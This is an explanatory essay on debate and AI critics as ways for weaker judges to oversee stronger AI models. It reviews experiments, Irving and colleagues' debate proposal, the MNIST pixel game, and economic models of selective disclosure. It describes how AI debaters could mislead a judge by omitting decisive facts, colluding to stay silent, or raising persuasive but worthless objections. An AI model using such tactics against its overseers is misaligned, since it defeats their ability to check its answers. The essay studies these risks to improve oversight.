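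The table gives the result for each pairing. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself, first under consultancy and then under debate.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
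| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy improved. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable, so the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

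Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges endorsed wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Their rate of rejecting correct solutions hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones if the verdict serves as a training reward, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. In consultancy, by contrast, the proposer's explanation tended to make judges more likely to accept wrong solutions as well as correct ones.

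Judges that read only the opening speeches did as well as judges that also read the second round, and in the three pairings that benefited, the two groups gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. An overseer who wants a verdict on one answer can therefore get nearly all of the benefit from a single independent criticism, with fewer resources. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the later speeches would be useful in training.

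### When criticism helps a weaker judge

The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, including the last two, which gained nothing. So bad checking by the critics doesn't explain why some pairings gained and others didn't.

The critic helped only in the pairings where it was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues measured this ability in both, showing the judge only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that benefited, slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing, and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing.

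The judges also behaved differently. In the successful pairings, they checked the criticism themselves. If the critic said that a program would fail on a certain input, the judge worked through the program with that input. In the other two pairings, the judges tended to summarise the disagreement between the proposer and the critic without working anything out. The judge in the gpt-oss pairing did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate, so the presence of a critic seems to have made it less careful.

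The hospital's judge could fail in the same way. Suppose the critic writes that the cheaper drug distorts a blood test and cites the laboratory report. The judge can check this by opening the report. If it only summarises the two positions, it will record that one AI favours the switch and the other doesn't, and will then have to decide which to believe. It may well believe the one that wrote more or sounded more confident.

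Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic, which seems sensible. An overseer needs cases with known answers to compare the critic and the judge on. The hospital might use old purchasing decisions in which a problem came to light later. It would then read some of the judge's reasoning to see whether the judge had opened the documents.

The evidence for the two conditions is thin, however. There were only five pairings. Both conditions held in three and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Nobody trained these critics to win, so the results don't show how a judge would fare against a critic that had learned to raise persuasive but worthless objections.

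In the successful pairings, the judge became about as good as its critic and no better, with a macro-F1 within 3 points of the critic's. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a bad solution rather than invented an objection to a good one. So if the critic overlooks the blood test, the judge will usually overlook it too.

Code and puzzles are also unusual in that the judge could see everything it needed, unlike in debates about a text that only the debaters can read. A program often fails because its author left out a case, such as an empty list, but the critic can prove the program wrong by naming one input on which it fails. The hospital's question stays open even after the critic has raised the blood test and the judge has found it in the laboratory report, because somebody still has to decide whether it outweighs the saving.

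### Deciding whether the point matters

Models often disagree about what is important. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade how serious it would be to lose particular details from a clinical note, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers wrote down what should count as critical, supporting or peripheral, two models agreed at 0.66. The second test used a different pair of models and different details, so the written guidance may not explain all of the increase, and models can agree but still be wrong.

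Still, this is a better use for a rubric than listing considerations. The hospital can state in advance that anything that could lead a doctor to misread a patient's condition is critical, and a judge can apply that rule to the blood test once a critic mentions it.

General rules are not enough when a decision depends on expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on one such decision, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. There is no answer key, so ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.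 The models they tested chose it between 41% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60% when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly.

The 77% human figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because the difference seemed clear. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. For ordinary proposals there may be no settled expert opinion for a model to match, and the same could be true of many omitted considerations.

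Some of the models' mistakes look avoidable. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. The models also gave too much weight to the question a proposal was written to answer. Their instructions were not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but when two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations indicated that this had decided their choice. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 did better, with 69% accuracy, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

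A judge with this habit could easily dismiss the blood test, because the hospital asked about replacing one drug with another and an objection about the laboratory's equipment may seem irrelevant. An overseer could guard against this by first asking a judge how serious the distorted test would be for patients, without mentioning the purchase, and then considering the answer when making the decision.

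A model that does well at other tasks may still lack this kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. For now, the hospital would do better to let a second AI look for objections and have its pharmacists and laboratory staff decide how much each objection matters.

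## The original debate proposal and its test with hidden pixels

Nobody rewarded the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested for winning, so a critic that missed a flaw lost nothing. Debate turns the critic into an opponent that gains by finding what the other AI left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AIs on questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided. Their game has two AIs, Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

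1. Alice and Bob see a question.
2. Each states an answer. Both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The instruction can be as simple as choosing whoever "said the most useful true thing".
5. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one AI gains, the other loses. Training pushes each AI to win as often as it can.

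Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the model can give its answer and stop at step 2.

Nobody assigns the AIs their sides. Suppose both are inclined to recommend the hospital's switch to the cheaper drug, but Bob has read the laboratory report. Bob can win by recommending a delay and citing the report, so Bob has a reason to object without being told to. This incentive depends on the game being zero-sum. If both AIs earned a reward whenever both answers looked good, each would have a reason to keep quiet about the other's omissions. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the resulting bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

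The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that the game has honest equilibria. In such an equilibrium, both AIs would tell the truth as convincingly as they could and look for details the other had missed, and neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. The matching claim for omissions would be that hiding a decisive fact is harder than bringing it up. That seems right when both AIs know the fact, since Bob can cite the laboratory report in one sentence. But if Bob never opened the report, Alice can hide it without effort. Soon afterwards, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questioned whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether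 people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues explain the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, but the judge can't tell from this whether a better destination exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which hadn't occurred to the judge. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks.

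By design, the judge never hears about Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers or Hawaii, which is warm and in the United States. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points and counterpoints as a tree, with a debate following a single path through it. The right answer depends on the whole tree, which nobody could read. But if both AIs choose the best available statement at every step, the side that wins the debate is the one the whole tree supports. Similarly, someone who plays the board game Go badly can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can get a fair idea of which of two professionals is stronger by watching one game to the end.

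A good debate could therefore score very badly on a rubric. A debate about the hospital's drugs might cover only the blood test and the replies to it, and mention none of the four items on the overseer's list. The evidence that nothing else matters is that an AI with every reason to raise a better point didn't raise one, which is weak evidence if the AI searched poorly.

Irving and colleagues also want the debate to continue, even if the judge already feels sure, until the losing side believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge may have been certain about Bali after Bob's first statement, having forgotten about passports, and just as certain about Alaska after Alice's reply, not knowing about the expedited service. Under this rule, the side that decides when to stop knows more than the judge and has the most to gain from going on.

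In practice, the limit on statements may end the debate before the argument is finished, and a judge who sees only the transcript might not be able to tell whether it was cut off. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working.

An AI that changes its answer loses. If Alice had responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. In training, this rule teaches Alice to open with the best answer.

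Under a harsher rule, a debater wins by refuting one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others stand. Without this rule, each side would have to answer every argument, and the debate would have to cover many paths instead of one. But an AI that volunteers a minor consideration gives its opponent something to attack, so the rule could discourage the disclosure that the hospital wants. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

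Decisions that depend on many small points remain difficult for debate. One AI can summarise their combined effect, and the other can challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues expect this to work if the points combine in a way as simple as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. A harder case would be two drawbacks of the cheaper drug that are harmless separately but serious together.

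### What another reply adds

Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to explain how much a debate adds to what the judge could work out alone. They replace the human judge with a program H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. H's running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, but the debaters have no such limit.

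In the table, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y". Alice chooses x and z, and Bob chooses y.

| Statements | Formula | Meaning | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | The judge can answer alone | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | Some x convinces the judge | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Some x convinces the judge whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| 3 | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | For some x, Alice has an answer to every reply | Σ₃P |
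| A number that grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | Alice can win however Bob plays | PSPACE |

With one statement, Alice can give the judge a witness, which is something the judge can check. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is a witness that the puzzle has a solution. Finding the grid may take a long time, but checking it is quick. A witness can prove that something exists, but the answer "Alaska" doesn't prove that there is no better destination.

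Bob's reply brings in completeness, because the formula now contains "for every", as Yin's definition of completeness does. The hospital's judge can't read every possible reply to "switch to the cheaper drug", but Bob can search for the most damaging one. If Alice's answer survives that reply, it survives all the others, so the judge has to read only one.

Alice may have an answer to that reply. Suppose Bob cites the blood test and the debate ends there. The judge would reject the switch, even if the laboratory is about to replace the test. Alice needs a third statement to tell the judge about the replacement, and Bob may then need a fourth to point out that the new test has the same problem. If the debate stops too early, the judge has to know the missing answer already, which defeats the purpose of the debate.

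This may be why the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment did no better with a second round of speeches. An input on which a program fails leaves the proposer with no useful reply, but objections to a purchasing decision are rarely that conclusive.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows as a fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements in a debate can grow in the same way, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge with which perfect play by the debaters gives the right answer.

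One of the proposal's examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a debate can expose an omission. The primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice leaves out 13 and claims that there are five. The rules require Alice to say how many are in each half of the range, and Alice says four below 8 and one from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then splits that half, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and none from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second count. After two more splits, the dispute is about 13 alone, and the judge only has to test whether 13 is prime. For a range of a million numbers, about 20 splits are enough.

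Bob could expose the omission because Alice's total was a claim about every number in the range. A recommendation to switch drugs includes no such claim. The hospital could require one, for example by asking Alice to say that the cheaper drug affects none of its laboratory tests. That statement would be false because of the blood test she left out, and Bob could refute it with the laboratory report. This only works if someone thinks to ask about laboratory tests. Asking for a broader claim, such as that the switch will not affect any other department, would require less foresight.

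The theorem describes what perfect debaters could do. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the 2018 protocol needs debaters with unlimited computing power, and that later protocols for more realistic debaters handle narrower classes of problems.

Even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from successive verdicts. It constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn to give the right answers, but cooperating debaters do after a fixed number of mistakes.

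Lechner and colleagues also find that a judge's errors can do disproportionate damage. In some cases, a learner that would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge can make a number proportional to d times k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from occasional errors, its error rate eventually falls to the rate of errors in the feedback, but with debate it may never fall that far. A human judge who is usually right may therefore be a much worse teacher than the theorem suggests.

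### Digits the judge can't see

Language models in 2018 were not good enough to debate in English, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on images. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on a black background. Two debaters see the whole image, while the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. Each debater names a digit. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time, three each in one version and two each in another. The judge then decides which of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better.

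The debaters can't lie about a pixel, so the dishonest one can deceive the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. In an example from OpenAI's web page about the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the image is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6, and Bob reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen white pixels. They kept it fixed during the debates because training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers, which an overseer who needs debate doesn't have. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does the same with language models, training the debaters on rewards from a weaker, fixed judge.

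The MNIST debaters had no training. A search program with full access to the judge chose their pixels, trying 10,000 continuations before each move. Irving and colleagues decided in advance which player would be honest. The experiment therefore tests whether honesty wins when both sides play well, not whether training would make an AI honest.

The table shows how often the judge ended up with the right digit:

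| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, both answers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When answers were fixed in advance, four pixels from a debate, half of them chosen by the liar, were far more informative than six random pixels. OpenAI's explanation is that an image is likely to contain more pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie.

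Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit to an answer. When the liar doesn't have to commit, it wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the honest player's two or three pixels have to rule out nine digits. If the liar has to claim that the image is a 6, the honest player can use every pixel to show that it isn't. The rule against switching from Alaska to Hawaii has the same effect. Likewise, an AI that argues against the cheaper drug should have to say what the hospital should do instead, so that the other side knows which alternative to criticise.

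Commitment left the judge two digits to choose from instead of ten. To offset this advantage, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any of the nine succeeded. They averaged over three runs for each lie, because taking the best of nine noisy results would favour the liar. Without this averaging, the judge's accuracy is 83.8% for four pixels and 87.7% for six.

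The honest player also did better when it moved second. With six pixels and a commitment to fixed answers, it won 90.4% of the time moving second and 87.4% moving first. Without commitment, the gap was much wider, with win rates of 81.5% and 67.4%. That version does badly on a general test suggested by Kovařík and Carey, which is to reverse the speaking order. They reason that a debate whose outcome depends heavily on who speaks last is probably a poor guide to the truth.

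However, comparing debate with random pixels overstates the benefit of debate, because an overseer's real alternative to two debaters is usually one AI arguing for its own answer. *my personal research agenda version 1*, a LessWrong post, compares debate with a single player in a small MNIST experiment that reveals squares instead of pixels. Debate recovered about 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that saw the whole image, and a single player that chose both the digit and the squares recovered about 90%. The set-up differs from the 2018 one, so the figures don't carry over exactly, but they suggest that adding an opponent contributed only a small part of the improvement over random evidence.

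### Why eights and nines fooled the judge

The judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the liar's successes were concentrated on two of them. The liar could pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, particularly easily.

Irving and colleagues think the failure was likely due to the rules of the game, which let players reveal only nonzero pixels, the ones that are not black. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, plus a few more that close its loops, so nearly every white pixel in a 5 is compatible with an 8. The best evidence against an 8 is the black pixels where its loops would close, but the honest player wasn't allowed to reveal them. The researchers don't report a version of the game in which players could reveal black pixels. That change would also have given the liar more pixels to choose from.

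So the honest player knew the decisive fact, wanted to disclose it and had turns to do so, but the rules allowed only evidence that something was present. The hospital would make the same mistake if it let debaters argue only by quoting documents. Bob could quote the laboratory report, but if the problem were that nobody had tested the cheaper drug on patients with kidney disease, he would have nothing to quote. The rules would have to let Bob say that no such study exists, and require Alice to produce one if there is one.

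Debaters can argue from what is missing more easily when they can use words. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debate whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and a third person judges without seeing it. The debaters may say anything, including lies, and mark rectangles on the image, but each can reveal only one pixel. In their example, Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says the picture shows a dog in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.

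The single pixel is less of a restriction than it seems. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so by not revealing it he effectively admits that she is right. The researchers report that the honest player usually won, but they played the games informally and give no figures.

### How much the judge has to read

A few pixels are usually enough to identify a digit, but other questions need more evidence. Kovařík and Carey turned the pixel game into a mathematical model in which two debaters take turns revealing true facts about the world, with N turns each. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the error can be as large as possible.

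Suppose the switch is safe only if ten separate conditions hold, and the judge starts out thinking each one is very unlikely. An honest player with nine turns can confirm nine conditions and still leave the judge convinced that the switch is unsafe. The dishonest player can win by spending its turns on irrelevant facts. To choose the debate's length, an overseer would need to know how many facts matter, which is close to knowing what a complete answer contains.

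Debaters can avoid this problem if they can make claims as well as reveal facts. Alice says that all ten conditions hold, Bob names one that doesn't, and the judge checks that one. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out the limits of this approach. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, across the input and the debate, to be sure of the right verdict. The measure counts only what the judge reads, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

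Their method is cross-examination. They break the computation that leads to the verdict into simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts the whole computation or names one step that is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, then looks at three bits, namely Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it. It takes log₂ s bits to name one step out of s, so

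number of bits read ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a computation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same method to the judge's own reasoning. They prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, a number that grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length n. Conversely, debate can efficiently decide any problem for which O(log n) bits are enough. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra fixed information for each input length. They also show that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits of the input and debate combined, and that letting the judge choose bits at random hardly helps.

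For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20, which is the minimum. If the judge's reasoning takes n² steps, the formula gives about 43, which is still very little to read.

These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds any faulty step. They also assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that everyone knows in advance exactly how the right verdict follows from the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the cases that matter most in practice as open problems, including debaters with limited computing power, judges that are opaque language models, and questions that depend on human values.

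The hardest assumption for the hospital to meet is that it knows in advance how the verdict follows from the input. It would need a rule that takes every relevant document and returns a decision about the drug. If whoever wrote the rule had never thought of blood tests, Alice could follow every step correctly, and Bob would have no error to point to.

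## Models of speakers who may omit facts but not lie

The debaters in the MNIST game could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. Economists have studied speakers under the same restriction since about 1980. Their usual example is a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, perhaps with a certificate. The seller may be vague or stay silent, but can't lie. Sanford Grossman's 1981 paper on warranties and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) laid the foundations for the result that a sufficiently sceptical buyer can learn everything the seller knows. If the same were true of an AI that chooses what to mention, the hospital could manage without a critic or an opponent.

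### How silence gives the seller away

Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, adapted the theory into a laboratory game. Only the seller knows the product's quality, which ranges from 1 to 4. The seller earns $4 for each unit sold. Before the sale, the seller names a set of qualities that must include the true one. If the quality is 3, the seller may say "3 or 4", or "1, 2, 3 or 4", which reveals nothing. The buyer then buys between one and four units. The table gives the buyer's payoff in dollars.

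| Units bought | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 | Quality 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

A buyer who knows the quality does best by buying that many units. Suppose the buyer doesn't know it and starts out thinking all four are equally likely.

1. If no seller ever discloses anything, the buyer expects $9.75 from one unit, $11.75 from two, $11.50 from three and $10 from four, and so buys two.
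2. A seller with quality 4 can sell four units instead of two by proving it, and does so. Silence now means quality 1, 2 or 3. Two units are still the buyer's best choice, with an average payoff of $12.
3. A seller with quality 3 can therefore sell three units instead of two by proving that the quality is at least 3. Silence now means 1 or 2, and the buyer expects $12 from either one unit or two.
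4. A seller with quality 2 is sure to sell two units by proving that the quality is at least 2, but might sell only one by staying silent. This seller speaks up too.
5. Only quality 1 is left, so a buyer who hears nothing buys one unit.

Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the worst product can say nothing, and the buyer will infer its quality from that silence. So the buyer ends up fully informed even though the seller's message can be incomplete.

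The reasoning gets harder as the message gets vaguer. Li and Schipper calculate that a buyer who hears the exact quality needs one level of reasoning, while a buyer who hears "1, 2, 3 or 4" needs seven. These levels include what the seller thinks about the buyer and what the buyer thinks about that. They recruited 372 students at the University of California, Davis. In sessions that used four qualities throughout, 75.7% of outcomes matched what unravelling predicts, compared with 11.7% expected from random choices. Between 59% and 99% of buyers' purchases fitted the theory, with a worse fit for vaguer messages. Most people can evidently be sceptical about a missing fact when they know which fact is missing.

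### What the buyer has to know

Unravelling requires the buyer to know that the seller has the information, that the seller can prove it at little or no cost, and which way the seller wants the buyer to err. An overseer can't be sure that an AI has the information, because the AI might not have found it.

Suppose the hospital does think of blood tests and asks the AI about them. It starts with a 10% suspicion that the cheaper drug distorts one. The AI wants to recommend the switch, and if it finds evidence that the drug is harmless to the tests, it will show it. If the hospital knows that the AI has looked into the matter and reached an answer, silence gives the AI away completely. But suppose there is only an even chance that the AI found an answer either way. If the drug distorts a test, the AI is silent because it either doesn't know or doesn't want to say. If the drug is harmless, the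 AI is silent half the time, from ignorance. After hearing nothing, the hospital should put the probability of a problem at

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

The AI's silence raises the hospital's estimate of the chance of a problem from 10% to only 18%. It would raise it to 100% if the AI were certain to know whether there was a problem. An AI that knows about the problem can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that doesn't know.

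The hospital in this example has already done the hard part, which was to think of blood tests. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when a decision maker can do without such knowledge. They examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, provided that the parties can prove what they say. Whether it does depends on the decision maker and on how far the parties' interests conflict:

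| Setting | What competition contributes |
|---|---|
| The decision maker reasons strategically, knows the relevant variables well and knows what the parties want | It may be unnecessary, since a lone party can be enough |
| The decision maker is unsophisticated or not well informed | It is not generally sufficient |
| The parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or the decision maker is trying to make the parties better off | It can reduce, or even eliminate, the need to know the relevant variables beforehand and to reason strategically |
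| Other settings | It works only together with "a sophisticated skepticism" |

The buyer in the four-quality game is in the first row. The hospital is in the second because it doesn't know that blood tests are relevant, so adding a second AI doesn't by itself guarantee full disclosure. The third row is the promising case for debate. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate Milgrom and Roberts's point as a condition on the speakers. If, whatever the state of the world, at least one speaker wants it known, the speakers together disclose everything.

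A debate between two AIs over whether a hospital should switch to a cheaper drug can meet this condition. If the cheaper drug distorts the blood test, the AI arguing against the switch has an incentive to say so. The AI arguing for the switch has an incentive to mention that the laboratory is about to replace the test, if that is true. The hospital doesn't need to have thought of either fact, or to infer anything from what an AI leaves out.

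The condition can fail if the debaters defend the wrong pair of answers. Suppose Alice argues for one cheap drug and Bob for another, and both drugs distort the test equally. The distortion gives neither debater an advantage, so neither has a reason to mention it. The hospital might learn which of the two drugs is better, but not that it should keep the one it has. In the original debate proposal, Bob can avoid this by answering "keep the current drug". An overseer who assigns the answers may exclude that option without realising it.

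The other possibility in the third row is a decision maker who wants what is best for the parties, such as a mediator. If a missing fact would lead the mediator to a decision that is better for the parties overall, at least one of them gains from that decision and has a reason to supply the fact. This doesn't help the hospital, which wants what is best for its patients, not for the two AIs.

### Facts the buyer has never thought of

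Someone may never have considered that a drug might distort a blood test. Economists call this unawareness, and it differs from having considered the possibility without knowing whether it is true. In a later paper, Li and Schipper describe unawareness as a "lack of conception rather than lack of information".

*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows how unawareness affects unravelling. Its example is a product whose quality is low or high and which may also have a second attribute, the feature.

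The feature makes a good product better and a poor one worse. In the model, a buyer unaware of the feature plays a smaller version of the game without it, and judges the product as if it lacked the feature. Any message that mentions the feature moves the buyer into the full game.

The table shows the outcome with the purchase sizes from Li and Schipper's later experiment.

| Product | Units sold if the buyer knows the feature exists | Units sold if the buyer is unaware of it at first |
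|---|---|---|
| Low quality, with feature | 1 | 2, because the seller doesn't mention the feature |
| Low quality, without feature | 2 | 2 |
| High quality, without feature | 3 | 3 |
| High quality, with feature | 4 | 4, because the seller mentions the feature |

The unaware buyer can be as suspicious as anyone about quality, and information about quality still unravels. But the seller in the first row can leave out the feature without arousing suspicion. Similarly, a hospital that had never thought about blood tests could draw the right conclusion from an AI's silence about side effects but would infer nothing from its silence about the tests.

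The hospital's overseer is a little better off than this buyer, because an overseer can know that something might be missing. That general suspicion isn't enough to start the unravelling, though. A seller with quality 4 escapes suspicion by proving the quality, but an AI that has left nothing out has no way to prove it. An overseer who marked down every answer for what it might omit would therefore mark down the complete ones too.

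In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) tested the theory on 804 students in California and Xi'an. For the first 15 rounds, quality was the product's only attribute. In round 16, the researchers introduced a feature and told either both players or only the seller about it. They focused on the worst product, for which a seller should expect to sell one unit if they mention the feature and two if they don't.

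Outcomes fitted unravelling in 53% of cases when both players knew about the feature and in 27% when only the seller did, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since a message that omits the feature can count as unravelling only if the buyer already knows about it. But contrary to the theory, 46 of the 66 sellers who could have left an unaware buyer uninformed mentioned the feature. The buyers they told often used the information poorly. Only 29% bought one unit, compared with 63% when both players had known from the start, and Li and Schipper attribute this to confusion.

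Some sellers had not noticed that the buyer was unaware of the feature. After the researchers made this clearer on the screen, 20 out of 32 still disclosed it. So people may volunteer a damaging fact even when nobody would notice its omission. This is encouraging, but the sellers had only one round to learn that withholding the fact is rewarded. A model in training gets a reward for each of thousands of answers, so it has far more opportunity to learn this. The buyers' confusion is a separate problem for debate, because a judge who first hears of the blood test halfway through has to work out on the spot how much it matters.

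*Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning* (Schipper and Woo, 2019) studies whether a rival can restore the unravelling in an election. In its model, voters may be unaware of some political issues and unsure where the candidates stand on others. A candidate's message raises some issues and gives some information about the candidate's own position on them. It can be vague or leave issues out, but it can't contain a lie. Each voter then chooses the candidate who seems closest to their own views on the issues raised in the campaign.

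If candidates can send different messages to different voters, the election result is the same as if every voter knew about every issue and every candidate's position. Competition is essential for making voters aware of issues, but unnecessary if they are only uncertain about the candidates' positions. Similarly, at the hospital, a sceptical overseer could get an AI to reveal the truth about a side effect already on the list, but would need an opponent to bring up the blood test.

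Schipper and Woo also give examples showing that the result can fail if there is no real competition, if candidates have to send everyone the same message, or if voters are bad at working out what a candidate's message implies. Public messages are a problem because an issue that wins over one group may put off another, so a candidate may prefer not to raise it. A debate before a single judge avoids this. Voters who reason poorly are a more relevant worry, and the remedy is negative campaigning, in which candidates also disclose facts about their opponents. In presidential elections, negative campaigning restores the result even when all messages are public, but parliamentary elections still require targeted messages. Debaters routinely attack each other's answers, so if Alice avoids the subject of laboratory tests, Bob can point this out and the judge doesn't have to notice it unaided.

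All these results assume, however, that the rival knows the fact.

### Feature debate

In the models so far, the audience can hear everything the speakers can prove. Kovařík and Carey limit how much the judge can hear in their model of the pixel game, which they call feature debate. A world is a list of features w₁, w₂, and so on, each with a value between 0 and 1. The judge's question is what value some function f(w) takes, also between 0 and 1. In the hospital example, f could be 1 if the switch is safe and 0 if it isn't.

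1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each names an answer, a₁ or a₂.
2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N.
3. The judge forms a final belief f̂, which is the average value of f across all the worlds that fit the 2N revealed features.
4. The first debater receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second receives the negative of this. Each therefore wants the judge's belief to end up closer to its own answer than to the other's.

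The debaters tell the truth about the features because the judge can check one and the opponent would point out a false one. But unlike the buyer in the four-quality game, the judge takes the revealed features at face value and never asks why a debater chose those and not others, so only the opponent can counter a misleading selection.

Such a debate is guaranteed to find the truth only if f depends on at most N features. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question for which debate can fail when f depends on more than N.

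The first is a conjunction, like the switch that is safe only if all ten conditions hold. The problem remains even if the judge gives each condition an even chance rather than a very low one. The judge then starts out believing there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the switch is safe. If all ten conditions do hold, an honest debater can raise this to only 1 in 64 with four turns and 1 in 2 with nine.

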